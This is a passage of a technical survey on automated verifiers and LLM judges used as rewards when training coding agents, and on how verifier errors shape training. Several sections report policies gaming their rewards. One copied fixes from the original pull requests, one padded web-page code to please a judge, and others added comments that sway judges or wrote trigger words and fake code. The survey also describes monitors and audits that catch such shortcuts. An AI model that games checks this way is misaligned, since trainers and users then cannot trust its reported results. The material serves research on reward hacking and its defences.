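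Training with real tests raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by only 1.8 points, or nine issues out of 500, over 50 steps, so coming close was fairly easy. Dockerless gained seven issues there and none on SWE-Bench Pro. The run with real tests also had an advantage because its agents worked in fully installed projects, where they could run the code as they went. A longer run would show more clearly whether training with the judge continues to produce similar results.

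Dockerless saves the work of installing each project, but it doesn't save computing time. Judging an attempt took about three minutes, longer than running the tests, although the attempt itself took 38 minutes on average. Avoiding installation could allow a more accurate reward for many of the pull requests that SWE-RL could only compare as text, as long as each one includes a developer's fix to serve as the reference.

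### Judging without the reference solution

Some judges score patches without a reference solution. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read the final patch and the full record of the agent's attempt, including every command and its output. In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) present R4P, a judge that reads four candidate patches for the same issue together and decides which are correct. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an agent explores the project and writes a checklist, which another model then applies to each patch.

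| | SWE-RM | R4P | Agentic Rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | The attempt and its patch | The issue and four patches | The issue, a checklist and one patch |
| Learned from | Test results for about 100,000 attempts | Test results for patches to 2,438 issues | No test results; it prompts existing models |
| Agreement with tests | AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 | 72.2% of patches | AUC of 0.886 |
| Use as a training reward | 54.8% of issues resolved when added to tests, 51.8% with tests alone | 26.2% of issues resolved | Not tried |

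The AUCs aren't comparable because each team used attempts by different agents. They can also overstate how useful a judge is for training. Suppose nine of ten attempts at an easy issue are correct, and one of ten at a hard issue. A judge that recognises only which issue is easy gives every attempt at the easy issue 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. Its AUC is 0.90, counting ties as half. But all the scores within each issue are equal, so every advantage in GRPO is zero and the policy learns nothing.

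Having the judge choose among attempts at the same issue is a better test. When Raghavendra and colleagues used their checklists to choose one of 16 attempts by a small Qwen model, 54.2% of the choices resolved the issue. Random choice would have given 39.6% and perfect choice 65.6%, so the checklists closed a little over half of the gap. Shum and colleagues used SWE-RM to choose among 32 attempts by another Qwen model, which raised its score from 51.6% to 62.0%. The DeepSWE verifier, which also reads the attempt and the patch, reached 53.2% on the same attempts. With a stronger Qwen model, the DeepSWE verifier's choices scored 66.2%, slightly worse than the 67.0% from taking one attempt.

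Those inputs also put the DeepSWE verifier at a disadvantage against Dockerless, which had access to the developer's solution. The DeepSWE verifier gave 0.035 to the matplotlib patch that Dockerless scored 0.996.

#### SWE-RM: a score added to the test result

Shum and colleagues got their best training result by combining the judge with tests. A patch that resolved the issue earned a reward of 1 plus the judge's score, which lies between 0 and 1. A patch that failed earned the score alone, and an unfinished attempt earned the score minus 0.5. The judge could rank attempts that had the same test result, so even groups in which every attempt failed produced an update. A policy trained on the judge's score alone improved faster at first but levelled off lower than one trained on the combination. On four other benchmarks, it did about as well as a policy trained on tests alone.

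Shum and colleagues also found that a judge can be good at choosing among attempts and still be a bad reward. Two early versions improved the choice by similar amounts, 4.7% and 4.5%, but training was steady with one and collapsed with the other. The judge behind the collapse had an AUC 0.095 lower, and its scores were poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated judge, about 70% of the patches that score around 0.7 are correct. They consider both AUC and calibration essential, but because the two judges differed in both, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

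#### R4P: comparing candidates with one another

Xu and colleagues found that models too often accept incorrect patches when they judge one at a time. Showing a model several patches together helps because the differences between them reveal details it would otherwise miss. For example, one patch may read a dictionary entry directly while another handles the case where the entry is missing. In training, R4P's reward was the fraction of the four patches it classified correctly. Random guesses rarely get all four right, so this reward favours sound reasoning more than a reward for a single yes-or-no answer would.

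R4P's accuracy of 72.2% is close to that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (71.6%) and below that of GPT-5 (76.2%); random guessing would give 50%. In one case, R4P accepted an incorrect patch to Django's handling of middleware, the components that process each web request in turn. Django prepared a variable called `handler` for each component and kept the changed version even when the component then did not load. A correct patch holds the prepared version in a temporary variable until the component has loaded. The patch R4P accepted instead loaded the component before preparing `handler`, which breaks components that need the prepared version. R4P's output correctly described this order, but a few lines later it described the patch as preparing `handler` before passing it on.

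Despite such errors, training on R4P's verdicts improved a coding model. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 1 for a patch that R4P accepted and 0 for any other. The trained model resolved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified, which they report as a 10.0% improvement over the untrained model. Together AI's DeepSWE started from the same model, was trained with real tests, and reached 42%. The difference between the two results can't be attributed to the reward alone, because Xu and colleagues' agent could only search and edit files, while DeepSWE could also run code.

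#### Agentic Rubrics: a checklist for each issue

Raghavendra and colleagues' agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes checklists of about 20 items on average. The items cover the size and location of the change, the requirements in the issue, how the program behaves when run, and signs of cheating such as weakened tests. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, and a patch's score is the weight of the items it meets divided by the total weight of all items.

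Suppose a checklist for the course page has three items: the page must open for a course with no scores (weight 3), the fix must be in `average` (weight 2), and the patch must not weaken any test (weight 1). A patch that puts the fix in `report` fails only the second item and scores 4/6, or 0.67. Real checklists contain similar items, such as one for a parser bug that requires the patch to add a method called `visit_Compare` to a particular class. Reading the project makes the items more specific, and it raised the share of successful choices by 4.0 points for one Qwen model and 1.4 for another. But a specific item can also tie the score to one solution, as a test that imports a function by name does.

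The developers' own patches scored only 0.82 on average on Claude Sonnet 4.5's checklists, although all of them pass the tests. They lost points mainly for making changes in places the checklist didn't include. A judge without access to the reference solution can therefore still favor one particular solution, in this case the one the model's checklist describes.

### Judges that learn the tests' mistakes

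Dockerless, SWE-RM and R4P were all trained on test results and evaluated against them. Where the developers' tests are wrong, the model is trained to repeat their errors, and the evaluation counts its correct judgments as mistakes when they disagree with the tests.

The way Zeng and colleagues selected training examples makes this worse. Suppose a patch fixes the pylint bug without a function called `get_annotation`, so it fails the tests. If GLM-5 investigates and judges the patch correct, they drop the example because the verdict contradicts the tests. If GLM-5 finds a reason to reject the patch, they keep it. Dockerless then learns that reason, and also learns to find one whenever a patch departs from the reference solution.

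Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their labels contain errors of this sort. They removed issues that no attempt had solved, since over-strict tests are a common cause, and they expect a large and varied training set to dilute the remaining errors. That may work for random errors, which a model can't learn to predict, but it works less well for systematic ones, such as tests that always favour the developer's structure. They also mention only fail-to-pass tests, so a patch that fixed the bug but broke something else could count as correct.

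Errors in the tests also make the accuracy figures less reliable. Among patches that pass developers' tests, Rajan's reviewers judged 6.9% wrong in one collection, and SWE-ABS rejected 19.8% in another. If half the patches in a sample pass, a judge that was right about every patch would therefore agree with the tests on only 90% to 97% of them, and on fewer if the tests also rejected some correct patches. The 93% accuracy that Ugare and Chandra report is already in that range, so a judge could raise its score further by predicting the tests' mistakes.

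Agentic Rubrics offers a partial check, because its checklists don't depend on test results. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklists, and had GPT-5 assess whether the objections were worthwhile. It approved 54% of the objections, mostly to patches that had missed the root cause or an unusual input. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the issue. GPT-5 had also applied the checklists, and it assessed the objections using the reference solution and the tests, so this isn't an independent count of the tests' errors.

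A model can also judge the tasks before training starts. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) had an agent read each issue with its tests and decide whether the issue was clear and whether the tests checked the requested behavior. Checked against human labels, the agent's judgments were more reliable for clarity than for the tests, and seeing the reference solution helped it judge the tests. Training only on the tasks it approved improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same. This filtering removes some unfair tests from the reward without needing a judge to overrule them patch by patch.

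### Comments and padding that sway a judge

A judge that reads code also reads whatever else the policy puts there. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took correct and wrong solutions to programming-contest problems and altered them in ways that don't affect how they run. Six models then judged each solution from the problem description, with no reference solution. These are the shares of Python solutions that two of them accepted:

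| Change to the code | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: wrong | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Variables renamed to random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| Comment suggesting that the author is a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
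| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |

Padding the code with six unused functions also raised the share of wrong solutions that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted, from 36.5% to 55.1%.

The "correct code" comment raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of correct and wrong solutions by similar amounts, so the model still told them apart about as well as before. This might do little harm in a one-off evaluation. In reinforcement learning, however, an attempt with the comment earns more reward on average than the same attempt without it, so the updates favour the comment whether or not the code works. Once every attempt includes the comment, it no longer affects the advantages, but by then training has taught the policy to write it.

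Moon and colleagues had the judge write test cases before deciding. This cut the average effect of the changes on wrong solutions from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but the judge then accepted only 63.8% of unaltered correct solutions, down from 79.7%. A trainer could delete comments before judging, as LLMergeJ's normalisation does before comparing text, but that would leave the renamed variables and unused functions.

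These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and the programs they judged are short. Moon and colleagues leave open whether a reference solution would make a judge harder to sway, though it would at least give the judge something to check a comment's claims against.

An agent's own account of its work can also sway the judge. Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent's written reasoning unduly affected the verdict, so they show their judge only the final patch. SWE-RM and the DeepSWE verifier read the whole attempt, which gives them useful evidence, such as the output of tests the agent ran, but an agent that confidently reports success may mislead them.

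### Judges under pressure from training

The Qwen Team observed a policy exploiting a judge while training models to build web pages. Such pages have no reference solution or simple tests, so a model scored the source code and screenshots of the finished page. The policy learned to write increasingly long code, which raised the score without a matching improvement in the pages. The team replaced this judge with one that plans clicks and other actions, has a program carry them out in a real browser, and scores recordings of what happened. Code length then stayed stable, and the policy did better on test tasks. The new judge still read the source code, but extra code no longer helped if the page didn't respond to a click.

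For bug fixes, the team found policies that earned the test reward by looking up the developer's original pull request. A copied fix would also get full marks from a text match or from a judge that sees the reference solution. The team added a monitor that checks each attempt for such shortcuts and lowers the reward if it finds one. They also had an agent regularly review new attempts for tricks that the monitor didn't yet recognise. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests using a shortcut was 28.6% without the monitor and 0.6% with it. The share that passed without a shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. These figures rely on the monitor to identify shortcuts, so an attempt that passed using a trick it missed is counted as passing without one.

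The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays reliable as a policy improves, so trainers have to keep updating the verifier. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in R4P, whose weights don't change after training, and suggest occasionally correcting it with issues that have good tests. Their policy showed no collapse in about 300 steps, and Dockerless's training lasted only 50 steps. Neither run was long enough to rule out that a policy would eventually learn to exploit the judge's errors.

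Trainers can also limit how much a judge's score affects the reward. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), as in SWE-RM's combined reward, an attempt that passes the tests always gets a higher reward than one that fails, whatever scores the judge gives them. This limits how much a policy can gain by producing patches that the judge overrates.

Despite this limit, the judge can still help a correct patch that fails the tests. Suppose one attempt in a group of four passes, another is correct but lacks a function name that the tests require, and two are broken. With tests alone, the correct patch that fails gets the same advantage as the broken ones, −0.58. If the judge scores the four attempts 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, SWE-RM's formula gives rewards of 1.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. That patch then has an advantage of +0.14, and the broken ones have −0.86. The judge can only help in this way if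 it hasn't learned from similar tests to reject the patch too.

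## How do a verifier's mistakes affect training?

Every verifier described so far accepts some wrong code or rejects some correct code. Two verifiers with the same error rates can train a policy very differently, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic. Randomly rejecting correct attempts mostly slows training. A verifier that always rejects a particular correct way of writing the code, as a text match does, trains the policy to avoid it.

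### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier gives rewards of 1 or 0, accepts a wrong solution with probability *a* and rejects a correct one with probability *b*. A correct solution then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so the gap between them is

$$(1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong solutions (*a* = 0.1) and rejects 30% of correct ones (*b* = 0.3), correct solutions earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. The gap is 1 − (*a* + *b*), or 0.6 here, so the updates favour correct code on average as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. At exactly 1, the rewards don't distinguish correct code from wrong code, and above 1 they favour wrong code.

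GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that the average advantage of a correct solution then exceeds that of a wrong one by (1 − *a* − *b*)/σ. Since σ is positive, the sign still depends only on the error rates, *a* and *b*. They conclude that as long as the gap, 1 − *a* − *b*, is positive, random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. With a gap of 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with errors added to the rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative.

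If half the attempts are correct, the verifier's accuracy is the average of 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*, so the gap equals twice the accuracy minus 1. Difflib's 73% accuracy on Ugare and Chandra's balanced sample gives a gap of 0.46, and the best judge's 93% gives a gap of 0.86.

These figures are only a rough guide when the reward is a continuous score. Difflib's 73% depends on a cut-off at 0.4, whereas SWE-RL used the similarity itself as the reward. Two groups of patches with the same number of errors at the cut-off can therefore produce opposite updates. If a correct patch scores 0.5 and a wrong one scores 0.9, the cut-off accepts both and makes one error, and the update favours the wrong patch. If the correct patch scores 0.39 and the wrong one 0.30, the cut-off rejects both and again makes one error, but the update favours the correct patch.

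AUC and calibration are better guides for such scores, and Shum and colleagues show how each affects training. The lower the AUC, the more often a wrong attempt outscores a correct one and pushes the update in the wrong direction. With perfect calibration, the average update is the same as if the reward were true correctness. A policy they trained using a judge with poor AUC and calibration resolved 21.0% of SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 33.0% for a policy trained with SWE-RM's score alone.

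### Errors tied to one solution

Unlike the formula for the gap, a match reward doesn't treat all correct solutions alike. Suppose a policy writes the developer's form 10% of the time, an equivalent form 40% of the time and wrong code 50% of the time. Under exact matching, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the developer's form has an advantage of 0.9/0.3 = +3, while the equivalent form and the wrong code both have −0.1/0.3 = −0.33.

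This verifier accepts no wrong code and rejects four-fifths of the correct code, so *a* = 0, *b* = 0.8 and the gap is 0.2. A verifier that rejected four-fifths of correct attempts at random would have the same error rates but a different effect:

| Attempt | Share of attempts | Perfect verifier | Random rejection (average) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's form | 10% | +1 | +0.33 | +3 |
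| Equivalent form | 40% | +1 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Wrong code | 50% | −1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Training makes both correct forms more likely when the verifier rejects correct solutions at random, but exact matching makes the policy's most common correct form less likely, as if it were wrong.

The total share of correct code can still grow under exact matching. In a simple model where a form's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, the probability of wrong code initially falls equally fast under both imperfect verifiers. But under exact matching, the developer's form gains all of that lost probability and also takes some from the equivalent form. This does little harm if the policy can learn which form the developer will choose.

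Rejecting correct solutions that differ from the developer's does more harm if the developer's choice is unpredictable. If the policy writes the developer's form only 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of sixteen attempts contain no match and provide no training signal. In most of the others, one attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26, whether or not they are correct. If the developer's choice was arbitrary, reinforcing it won't help on the next task, while the penalty discourages the forms that the policy normally uses.

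The damage from a mistaken reference solution also depends on what the policy writes. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong label affects this kind of training only if the policy can produce an answer that matches it. Under exact matching, a developer's bug earns no reward unless a rollout repeats it. The risk comes from bugs that a model would also write, such as a forgotten edge case.

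### Deliberate errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer, then introduced specific kinds of error into the verifier. With a correct verifier, the share of right answers rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% delayed this improvement but barely changed the final result.

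Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning. In one run, the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark for equations. The model stopped using the mark and then learned arithmetic almost as well as before. In a more extreme run, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo, the other model, learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

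Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every attempt earned the reward by about step 50, and improvement stopped. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word, mostly continued to reason correctly, and levelled off below its normal accuracy. When the word was "python", the model began writing fake code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

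The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results. With the trigger words, the outcome depended on how often the model already used them and whether answers containing them tended to be right.

A match reward's mistakes are mostly false negatives, so these results are somewhat reassuring. But the arithmetic verifier accepted the same format for every question, so a model can learn it once and use it everywhere. Developers' choices vary between projects and sometimes within one. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every answer in a domain, the model learns nothing about that domain. A task with an unpredictable reference solution is close to that case.

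Researchers disagree about how much random error training can tolerate. According to Egashira and colleagues, one earlier team reported little loss with up to 40% of rewards flipped, while another found a stronger effect. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier claims of robustness relied on contaminated datasets. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* directly tests whether more computing power makes up for errors. Two small Qwen models learned school mathematics with injected errors, and the loss in accuracy persisted even with many more rollouts per question. That counts against Rad and colleagues' prediction, although their theory concerns more training steps rather than more rollouts per question. Both the arithmetic and the school mathematics have short answers with one correct value,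 so neither result necessarily carries over to code.

### Leaky tests on short Python problems

The most careful experiment on code, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), concerns false positives from real tests. It used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps, rewarding some copies with the original tests and others with the extra tests. Zhang ran each version with five random seeds and preregistered the main analysis.

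On 292 held-out problems, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand to accept a gap below 1.5 points. That margin is generous, because training improved either version by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP exercises. The result rules out a large loss from leaving out the extra tests, but losing a quarter of the improvement from training would be hard to detect.

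The original tests rewarded some wrong code. On the exercises that a check before training had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other exercises. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests and found that about 48% contained real errors. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, so the comparison is between two imperfect verifiers.

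The policy didn't learn to seek out the leaks. The share of rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests stayed level throughout training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Two other small models gave similar results, and their share didn't grow in runs of 800 steps either. One likely reason is that a wrong answer rewarded on one MBPP exercise is of no use on the next, whereas the word "python" earned a reward on every sum.

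That may change with larger models, longer training or agents that can find a trick that works across many tasks. Rajan cites Arctic-SWE, a project that strengthened the tests in three collections of repository tasks and reported better results from training. The MBPP experiment also provides little evidence about rewards based on matching, whose main error is to reject correct code.

### Correct answers marked wrong

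The best measurements of false negatives during training come from mathematics. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a rule-based verifier that compares a model's final answer with a reference answer. Of 226,000 answers the verifier had marked wrong, two language models agreed that 38.5% were correct. A manual check of 200 of those confirmed all but one. The rules failed mostly on answers containing ordinary words, unusual formatting or different notation.

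During GRPO training, the verifier rejected correct answers in about 20% of rollouts. Early on, it marked every rollout wrong for 50% of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%. For the 15% of questions that make up the difference, the policy had produced a correct answer but learned nothing from it.

Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. On questions chosen because their answers are hard to verify, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.6% when trained with the rules alone and 68.7% when trained with TinyV as well. Across four sets of questions, the average score rose from 51.8% to 54.5%, though the score on one set fell slightly. Rechecking added 6% to the computation used in training.

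A second verifier's task is harder for code than it was for TinyV, because judging a patch requires working out how a program behaves rather than recognising that two short expressions are equal. But the first verifier may also reject a much larger share of correct attempts for code, so the potential gain could be larger.

### Does training narrow the range of solutions?

Even a perfect verifier may reduce variety. In Rad and colleagues' theory, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever correct form was most common at the start, because the policy samples that form more often and so reinforces it more often. If *yᵢ* is a form's share of all the correct attempts, the form gains on the others when

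$$y_i > \sum_j y_j^2$$

In the two-forms example, the equivalent form makes up 80% of the correct attempts and the developer's form 20%. The sum of squares is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which is below the equivalent form's share and above the developer's, so with a perfect verifier the equivalent form would eventually replace the developer's. On this theory, both rewards narrow the policy's solutions, but exact matching narrows them to the developer's form instead of the one the policy already produced most often.

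The experimental evidence on this is indirect. The arithmetic models that stopped using a formatting mark, or stopped writing in English, show that a policy can learn a style purely because the verifier accepts it. For code, Wang and colleagues compared rewards for Nemotron-Cascade. When files were found by search, training on text similarity raised the average share of issues resolved but slightly lowered the share resolved at least once in four attempts, which could mean the attempts had become more alike. But the drop was only two issues out of 500, and both shares rose when the model was given the right files. Neither share measures how much the code itself varied.

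Learning a developer's style can help, since a maintainer may prefer a patch that follows the project's conventions. But it makes a model less useful for tools that generate many attempts and pick the best, because if every attempt uses the same idea, they all fail when that idea is wrong.

### Which error each remedy reduces

If a trainer knows the error rates, the simplest remedy is to correct the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two such corrections. The one they call backward replaces the reward *r* with one that is right on average, which for rewards of 1 and 0 means

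$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

Correct solutions then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0. Models trained with the other correction, called forward, learned faster and stayed stable when the verifier made more errors. Both corrections worked better than none. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) describes a similar approach that first estimates how often rewards flip.

Such corrections can't fix a match reward. In the two-forms example, *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.8, so the backward formula raises the reward for a match from 1 to 5 but leaves the equivalent form at 0, the same reward as wrong code. Standard GRPO would also cancel the increase, because its advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards. A remedy has to distinguish the equivalent form from wrong code to help it.

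The table shows four other remedies applied to the same example. The third assumes a verifier that identifies all the wrong code but can't classify the equivalent form. The fourth assumes a second verifier that accepts 70% of the equivalent attempts and 10% of the wrong ones.

| Remedy | Mainly reduces | Developer's form | Equivalent form | Wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact match) | – | +3 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
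| Drop the task | False negatives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add the equivalent form as a second reference | False negatives | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Leave uncertain attempts out of the update | Both, where the verifier is unsure | +2.24 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Recheck rejected attempts (average) | False negatives | +1.15 | +0.55 | −0.67 |

Dropping tasks with unpredictable answers is easy, but the model then learns nothing from them. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on questions with easily checked answers scored 53.0% on the hard-to-verify set, while one trained on harder-to-check questions with the flawed rules scored 58.6%. The two sets of questions differed in other ways, so verification may not explain the whole gap. With a match reward, dropping tasks that the policy never matches saves computing time but doesn't change what the policy learns; the harm comes from tasks it occasionally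 matches by luck.

Using several references works well if they cover most of the correct forms. If they cover only some, the correct forms left out can be penalized more than under a single reference. Suppose the second reference matches half of the equivalent attempts, so that 30% of all attempts now receive the reward. Accepted attempts get +1.53, but the remaining correct ones get −0.65, about twice their earlier penalty. A trainer could collect extra references from other models' patches that pass the tests, but the policy would receive the full reward every time it repeated a wrong patch from that set.

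Leaving an attempt out of the update when the verifier is unsure about it is neutral, but giving it a fixed reward of 0.5 isn't, because each reward is judged against the group's mean. In the example, 0.5 would put the equivalent attempts above the mean of 0.3, and any wrong code that the verifier was unsure about would benefit in the same way. LLMergeJ's reward of 0.1 for leaving a conflict in place is different because it rewards caution by the policy, not the verifier. The verifier also has to recognise some code as definitely wrong, which a text match can't do. If it treated every mismatch as uncertain, only matches would remain, all with the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing. Even careful reviewers were unsure about most of the PatchDiff patches they inspected.

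Rechecking rejected attempts is the only one of the four that can credit correct forms nobody listed in advance. It can also turn correctly rejected code into false positives. If the second verifier accepts a share *s* of the wrongly rejected attempts and a share *f* of the rightly rejected ones, the gap changes by

$$bs - (1 - a)f$$

Suppose the first verifier accepts no wrong code (*a* = 0) but rejects 80% of correct code (*b* = 0.8). If a second verifier rechecks the rejected code and accepts 70% of the correct solutions (*s* = 0.7) and 10% of the wrong ones (*f* = 0.1), the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong code grows from 0.2 to 0.66. If the first verifier rejected only 5% of correct code, the same recheck would shrink the gap. Rechecking therefore suits a text match much better than a good set of tests. The policy may also learn to write wrong code that the second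 verifier accepts, for example by adding comments that sway a judge, which would raise *f* during training.

None of these four remedies deals with wrong code that the verifier confidently accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that a trainer generally can't detect such errors from training alone, because a wrongly accepted solution earns the same reward as a correct one. Detecting them requires separate evidence of correctness, from stronger tests or a more thorough check of a sample of accepted attempts.

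Repairing tests is easier if the trainer knows which exercises have weak ones. Zhang drew 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and ran them against both sets of tests, which predicted fairly accurately which exercises would reward wrong code in training. Repairing the tests of 18 exercises would have removed about half of the rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests. Writing better tests automatically is less reliable. Rajan found that 65 of the 105 tests a model wrote to catch known wrong patches failed on the developer's own fix. Using such tests for rewards would replace false positives with false negatives.

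Spot checks during training can also work if there are enough of them. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier on one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus in arithmetic, but preventing the collapse required using it on half the steps. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) reports a similar threshold for programming puzzles from LeetCode. One auditing method failed to suppress reward hacking with an audit budget of 0.1 but succeeded with 0.2. It also succeeded with 0.1 when each correction was made about three times as large.
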